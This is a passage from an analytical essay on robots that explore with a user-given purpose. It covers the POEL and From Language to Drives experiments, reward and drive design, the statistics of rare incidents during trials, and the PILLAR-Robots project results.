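van Lier and colleagues report no trials, and they leave open who would oversee the stages and which laws would enforce them. These gaps are more serious than they may look, because two of the difficulties that defeated full alignment return inside the framework. Somebody has to choose the experts and stakeholders who decide what is acceptable, which is again a question of whose values count. And somebody has to build the envelope into a machine that learns. "Don't open personal bags" is as hard to encode as a boundary on learning as it was as a value, since the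 robot must still tell a handbag from a shopping bag. Even the much simpler rule that a legged robot should stay upright acted as a learned penalty in URSA, with no guarantee against falls.

A defender could answer that the framework's authorities decide about one robot in one setting and can reverse their decision. That is easier than permanently settling a society's values. The envelope is harder to defend because the paper gives no method for enforcing it.

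The analogy with animals is also weaker for robots designed to keep adding skills. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years, and a dog's abilities change little from one generation to the next. *Position* (2026), which argues that safety must come before deploying open-ended AI agents, lists loss of predictability among the risks that follow from these agents' defining properties. A robot's body limits what it can do, but tools extend those limits, as the joystick did for Forestier's robot torso.

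Rare incidents are a particular problem for the trial stage. Suppose a robot does something unacceptable on average once in 10,000 hours of exploration. A museum that supervises it for 1,000 hours has about a 90% chance of seeing no incidents. If 100,000 households then each let one of these robots explore for a day, there would be about 240 incidents over 2.4 million hours. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000 hours, the museum would need roughly 30,000 hours without an incident, which would take one robot almost three and a half years of running day and night.

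A hundred robots could get through those hours in less than two weeks. But the calculation assumes that the rate stays the same. A robot that has learned to open drawers since the trial began can reach things it couldn't reach before, so the hours it spent without that skill are weak evidence of what it will do now.

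## An experiment in focusing exploration on what the user wants

Suppose the kitchen robot has time for 1,000 attempts before Monday and spreads them evenly over 50 kinds of task, so each kind gets 20. If its owner needs only five of the 50, only 100 attempts were useful. If those five were known in advance, the robot could give each one 200 attempts, but it would have no practice at a sixth if the owner later asked for one.

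Ten times the practice doesn't make a robot ten times as good. Assume, for illustration, that its success rate after $n$ attempts is

$$c(n) = 1 - e^{-n/k}$$

where $k$ is larger for harder tasks. After $k$ attempts, the robot succeeds about 63% of the time. The last column of the table shows how many of the owner's requests can fall outside the five before the robot that practised everything becomes the better choice.

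| Difficulty | $k$ | Success after 20 attempts | Success after 200 attempts | Focus is better if outside requests are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 86% | 100% | 14% |
| Moderate | 50 | 33% | 98% | 66% |
| Hard | 500 | 4% | 33% | 88% |

Focusing exploration therefore helps most on hard tasks, where practice spread across many skills achieves almost nothing. On easy tasks, a robot that practises everything loses little performance and is prepared for unexpected requests. The formula ignores the overlap between skills, which makes it less harmful to focus on the wrong skills or to spread practice too thinly.

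### How POEL narrows the search

In 2025, Cartoni and colleagues built Purpose-Directed Open-Ended Learning (POEL), a learning system that uses a purpose to focus a robot's practice. A purpose stands for a class of tasks. For example, a user might want the robot to do tasks with toys, such as gathering them from the floor, sorting them into containers or arranging them on a shelf. The robot doesn't know which of these tasks the user will choose, but it can guess that all of them will involve toys.

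The user speaks a purpose, such as "learn to manipulate blue objects", which speech recognition software turns into text. An object detector, trained on images from the same simulation, then lists the objects in the scene and their positions. Given the purpose and the list, a language model called LLaVA selects the relevant objects. The system starts the arm near one of them.

From there the robot explores as LEXA does, but with two rewards added to ensemble disagreement:

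$$r = r_{\text{dis}} + r_{\text{near}} + r_{\text{lift}}$$

The reward $r_{\text{near}}$ is 1 if the gripper is within 15 cm of the chosen object, and $r_{\text{lift}}$ is 1 if that object is at least 5 cm above its starting height. Each is 0 otherwise. All three rewards have equal weight. One component of the world model estimates whether the gripper is near the object and another estimates whether the object is lifted, so the robot can also earn these rewards in imagined rollouts.

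Suppose disagreement is 0.2 everywhere. Waving the arm in empty space earns a reward of 0.2, and so does lifting the red cube on the far side of the table. Holding the gripper beside the blue cube earns 1.2, and lifting the blue cube earns 2.2. Moving the gripper from 60 cm away from the blue cube to 20 cm away earns nothing extra, so without the helpful starting position the arm might take a long time to find the extra reward.

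The two new rewards also do not decrease over time. A robot that holds the blue cube motionless in the air earns at least 2 at every step, even when it has nothing left to learn there. The disagreement reward still encourages it to carry the cube around or drop it, but how strongly depends on the size of the disagreement signal. SENSEI reduced this problem by cutting the weight of its interest reward to a tenth once a situation was interesting enough.

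The added rewards apply only to the explorer. LEXA's achiever still takes its practice goals from images in the robot's own recordings. If 5% of those images show the blue cube in a new place, roughly 5% of the practice goals will too. If the explorer's changed behaviour raises that share to 40%, the achiever will practise moving the cube about eight times as often, even though it receives no information about what the user wants.

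### Three cubes and two boxes

Cartoni and colleagues tested POEL on a simulated Kuka arm in the middle of a table, surrounded by two boxes and a red, a green and a blue cube. The robot received 64-by-64-pixel images of the scene and controlled five joints. They trained it with the purpose of manipulating either blue objects or green ones. The red cube was always a distractor.

After the robot had explored, the researchers gave it 24 goals as images. Six showed poses of the arm, two required reaching a cube, eight required pushing one, and eight required picking one up and putting it in a particular box. The 18 goals with cubes were divided equally between blue and green, so nine matched each purpose. A push counted as a success if the cube ended up within 15 cm of its target. This is lenient, since a cube that far away would score only 0.125 out of 1 in the REAL benchmark.

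The competitors were LEXA and a version of ALAN. ALAN's code was not available, so Cartoni and colleagues built their own version by adding two of its main features to LEXA: starting the gripper near objects and rewarding changes in the scene. They did nine training runs for LEXA and three for every other condition.

POEL did better than both competitors at goals that involved the cube named in its purpose. It learned to pick up that cube and put it in a box, which LEXA and the ALAN version had not begun to learn. It also improved at pushing, although neither added reward refers to pushing. All the systems performed similarly on the poses, with the ALAN version slightly behind.

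POEL did worse than its competitors with the cube that the purpose left out. Since the competitors could not put cubes in boxes anyway, POEL must have been worse at reaching and pushing. A robot that had explored without a purpose would have better served a user who asked for blue objects and later wanted the green cube pushed aside.

In the example with 1,000 attempts, the robot could hedge against such a change of mind by using 800 on the five chosen kinds of task and spreading the other 200 over all 50. The chosen kinds would then get 164 attempts each, and the rest would get four each. At moderate difficulty, the success rate falls from 98% to 96% on the chosen kinds and rises from 0 to 8% on the others. This split raises the overall success rate if more than about a fifth of the owner's requests fall outside the five. POEL still explores somewhat broadly because the disagreement reward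 still applies to unfamiliar situations anywhere on the table, but Cartoni and colleagues did not vary the weights to find the best balance.

### How much of the gain comes from the purpose

POEL had more help than LEXA. It started near a useful object and received a reward for lifting, which is a large part of putting a cube in a box. This help could explain some of POEL's lead, regardless of which cube the robot applied it to. Cartoni helped design the REAL competition, whose rules would probably have excluded a lifting reward because it was tailored to the test.

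The experiment does include a useful control, because the robots trained with the blue purpose and those trained with the green purpose had the same aids and differed only in the cube they applied them to. Each group did better than the competitors with its own cube and lost some performance with the other. This is good evidence that a purpose can direct what a robot learns. It doesn't show that the robot needed directing, because a robot with the same aids for every cube might have learned to handle all three.

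Researchers usually answer such questions with *ablations*, experiments that remove or change one part of a system at a time. Three would help here.

| Starting position | Added rewards | What a comparison with POEL would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Near a cube chosen at random | For handling any cube | The benefit of choosing the relevant object |
| Near the relevant cube | None | The benefit of the two rewards |
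| The same for every attempt | For handling the relevant cube | The benefit of the starting position |

A robot without the starting position and the rewards arguably has little purpose, since the purpose takes effect through them. This applies to the last two rows, but the robot in the top row keeps both aids and loses only the choice of object. If it learned to put all three cubes in boxes, that would be mostly because of the lifting reward. The ALAN version partly tests the effect of the starting position, since it also began near objects and still never learned pick-and-place.

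Running each of the three ablations three times would take 18 to 45 days on one graphics processor, if each run takes two to five days as in LEXA's original experiments. That is a moderate amount of computing to answer the main question about the method.

More runs would help too. Cartoni and colleagues call POEL's advantage significant but report no significance test. With only three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 standard errors on either side of the average, compared with 2.3 for nine runs. The pick-and-place results are the least likely to be due to chance, since the competitors had not started to learn that task.

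The scene also made a purpose easy to apply but limited how much it could help. Choosing the blue cube for a purpose that mentions blue objects takes little reasoning. In a kitchen, the language model would have to make harder judgements, such as whether "help with breakfast" includes the spoon drawer. The benefit was limited because a robot that divided its practice equally among three cubes could at most triple its practice with one of them by ignoring the other two. With 50 objects, the same focus could multiply it by 50. POEL's advantage might therefore be larger in a real home, if the language model chose the right objects.

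Another limit of a list of relevant objects is that it can't specify what the robot should avoid, and more objects would make this problem worse. If the owner wants the robot to practise with fruit and leave an antique bowl alone, the language model can omit the bowl from the list. The robot then gets no extra reward for touching the bowl, but it also gets no penalty for knocking it off the table while reaching for an apple. POEL therefore addresses irrelevant practice but does almost nothing to prevent unacceptable exploration.

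### Turning a vague request into something a robot can pursue

*From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) describes a system that asks the user what they mean. It translates a purpose into missions, and then into *drives*, formulas that measure how urgent each mission is. A drive is zero when its mission is complete and grows as the situation gets further from completion.

One language model discusses the request with the user until the user confirms that the robot has understood. A second model breaks the agreed purpose into missions, each with a weight, and a third writes a drive for each mission as a line of Python code. The user can also show the system a picture of the result they want.

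The researchers wrote 15 vague requests for each of three goals: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders by size. A typical request was to place the apples "where they belong". They used a program to score how close each request was in meaning to a detailed description they had written by hand, with 1 for identical meaning. The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Pictures improved the language model's interpretation when it couldn't ask questions, but conversation improved it more. The conversation took an average of three rounds with a picture. Without one, it averaged 4.5 rounds and sometimes took as many as 11.

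This score is a weak measure of alignment. A description that puts the red apple on the left instead of the right could still score highly, because it shares nearly all its words with the correct one. An expert also judged whether the missions and drives would produce the intended result, which is a more useful check. Conversation clearly raised the share of valid missions, but the drives for stacking were still invalid in 6 of 15 cases. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute this to ambiguities that remained in the agreed purpose.

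Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues also noticed that a clear purpose produced essentially the same drives every time they ran the translation, while an ambiguous one often produced different drives. The system could treat such differences as a warning. If five translations of "tidy the table" differ on whether the newspaper should go in the bin, the robot should ask the user before it practises. This would take a few more calls to a language model and could save hours of practice on the wrong thing, but so far they have only suggested it.

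Their published example for the apples shows how hard the drives are to get right. It has four missions: red apple in hand, red apple on the right side of the table, green apple in hand, and green apple on the left. The weights are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, to reflect the intended order. The drive for holding the red apple is

$$|\text{gripper} - 1| + |x_{\text{robot}} - x_{\text{red}}| + |y_{\text{robot}} - y_{\text{red}}|$$

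where the gripper reading is 1 when the robot is holding something. The drive for holding the green apple has the same form. The drives for placing the apples fall to zero once each apple is on its own side.

Suppose the robot has finished, with the red apple at $x = 0.8$, the green apple at $x = 0.2$, and its hand at the same $y$ position as both. The table shows each drive multiplied by its weight, and the sum of these products.

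| Situation | Hold red | Place red | Hold green | Place green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples sorted, empty hand at $x = 0.5$ | 0.26 | 0 | 0.78 | 0 | 1.04 |
| Apples sorted, hand holding the green apple | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

A robot that tried to minimise this total would finish sorting the apples and then pick the green one up again. The system can avoid this if it treats the missions as stages and stops after the last one, or if someone removes the missions for holding things once they are no longer needed. The formulas are at least short enough that a person can read them and find the problem, which is much harder with a neural network trained to follow instructions.

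Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues also ran the whole system on a robot, in simulation and with a physical arm. The robot had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials each, the robot consistently needed three or four steps, close to the minimum, and did better than a robot guided by novelty alone.

Novelty is a weak baseline here, because a robot that seeks novelty has no information about the cylinder, the box or the button. The purpose in this test was also a single task that the robot knew from the start, whereas POEL's robot had to prepare for several tasks it had not seen, which is closer to the kitchen robot's free day. *From Language to Drives* is therefore better evidence that people can communicate a purpose to a robot than that a purpose improves free exploration.

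### Fruit, museums and workshops

Both systems came out of the PILLAR-Robots project, which ran from October 2022 to September 2026. Its six partners planned to test robots that learn with a purpose in three fields: food and agriculture, education and entertainment, and industry or retail. The project's target was technology readiness level 5, according to *Robots that can "think" autonomously in purposeful ways for real-life scenarios*, its official description in the EU's research database, CORDIS. Level 5 on the EU's nine-level scale means the technology works in a realistic setting but is still far from a finished product.

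The project's coordinator announced the results in November 2026. According to Universidade da Coruña's *O CITIC da UDC impulsa unha nova xeración de robots* (2026), the Italian partner built robots that handle, select and sort fruit and vegetables by features such as size and shape. The Coruña team built a museum guide on TIAGo, a wheeled robot made by the partner company PAL Robotics, and a setting in which students learn to program a small robot called Robobo. For industry, Sorbonne University developed QD-Grasp, a family of evolutionary algorithms that improve how robots grasp, and PAL Robotics built an assistant for workers in non-automated workshops.

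The fruit sorter is the most similar to the kitchen robot, and it does the task that the purpose framework uses as its main example. The coordinator says that the project implemented and validated its learning architecture in all three fields. But the announcement doesn't include success rates or how much of each robot's behaviour came from its own exploration rather than from programming or training for a known job. The second omission matters because a robot can be a good museum guide without having learned anything before it got the job.

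CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the project's work up to March 2025, lists a 20% saving or gain in productivity and a 20% reduction in staff supervision among the hoped-for long-term effects. Universidade da Coruña reports no measurements of either. Measuring supervision would be especially useful, because a robot exploring in a packing plant needs someone to pick up the fruit it drops. To show that a purpose makes this exploration more worthwhile, the project would have to let the fruit sorter practise for the same number of hours with and without one, then test it on kinds of fruit or sorting rules that nobody had mentioned during practice.
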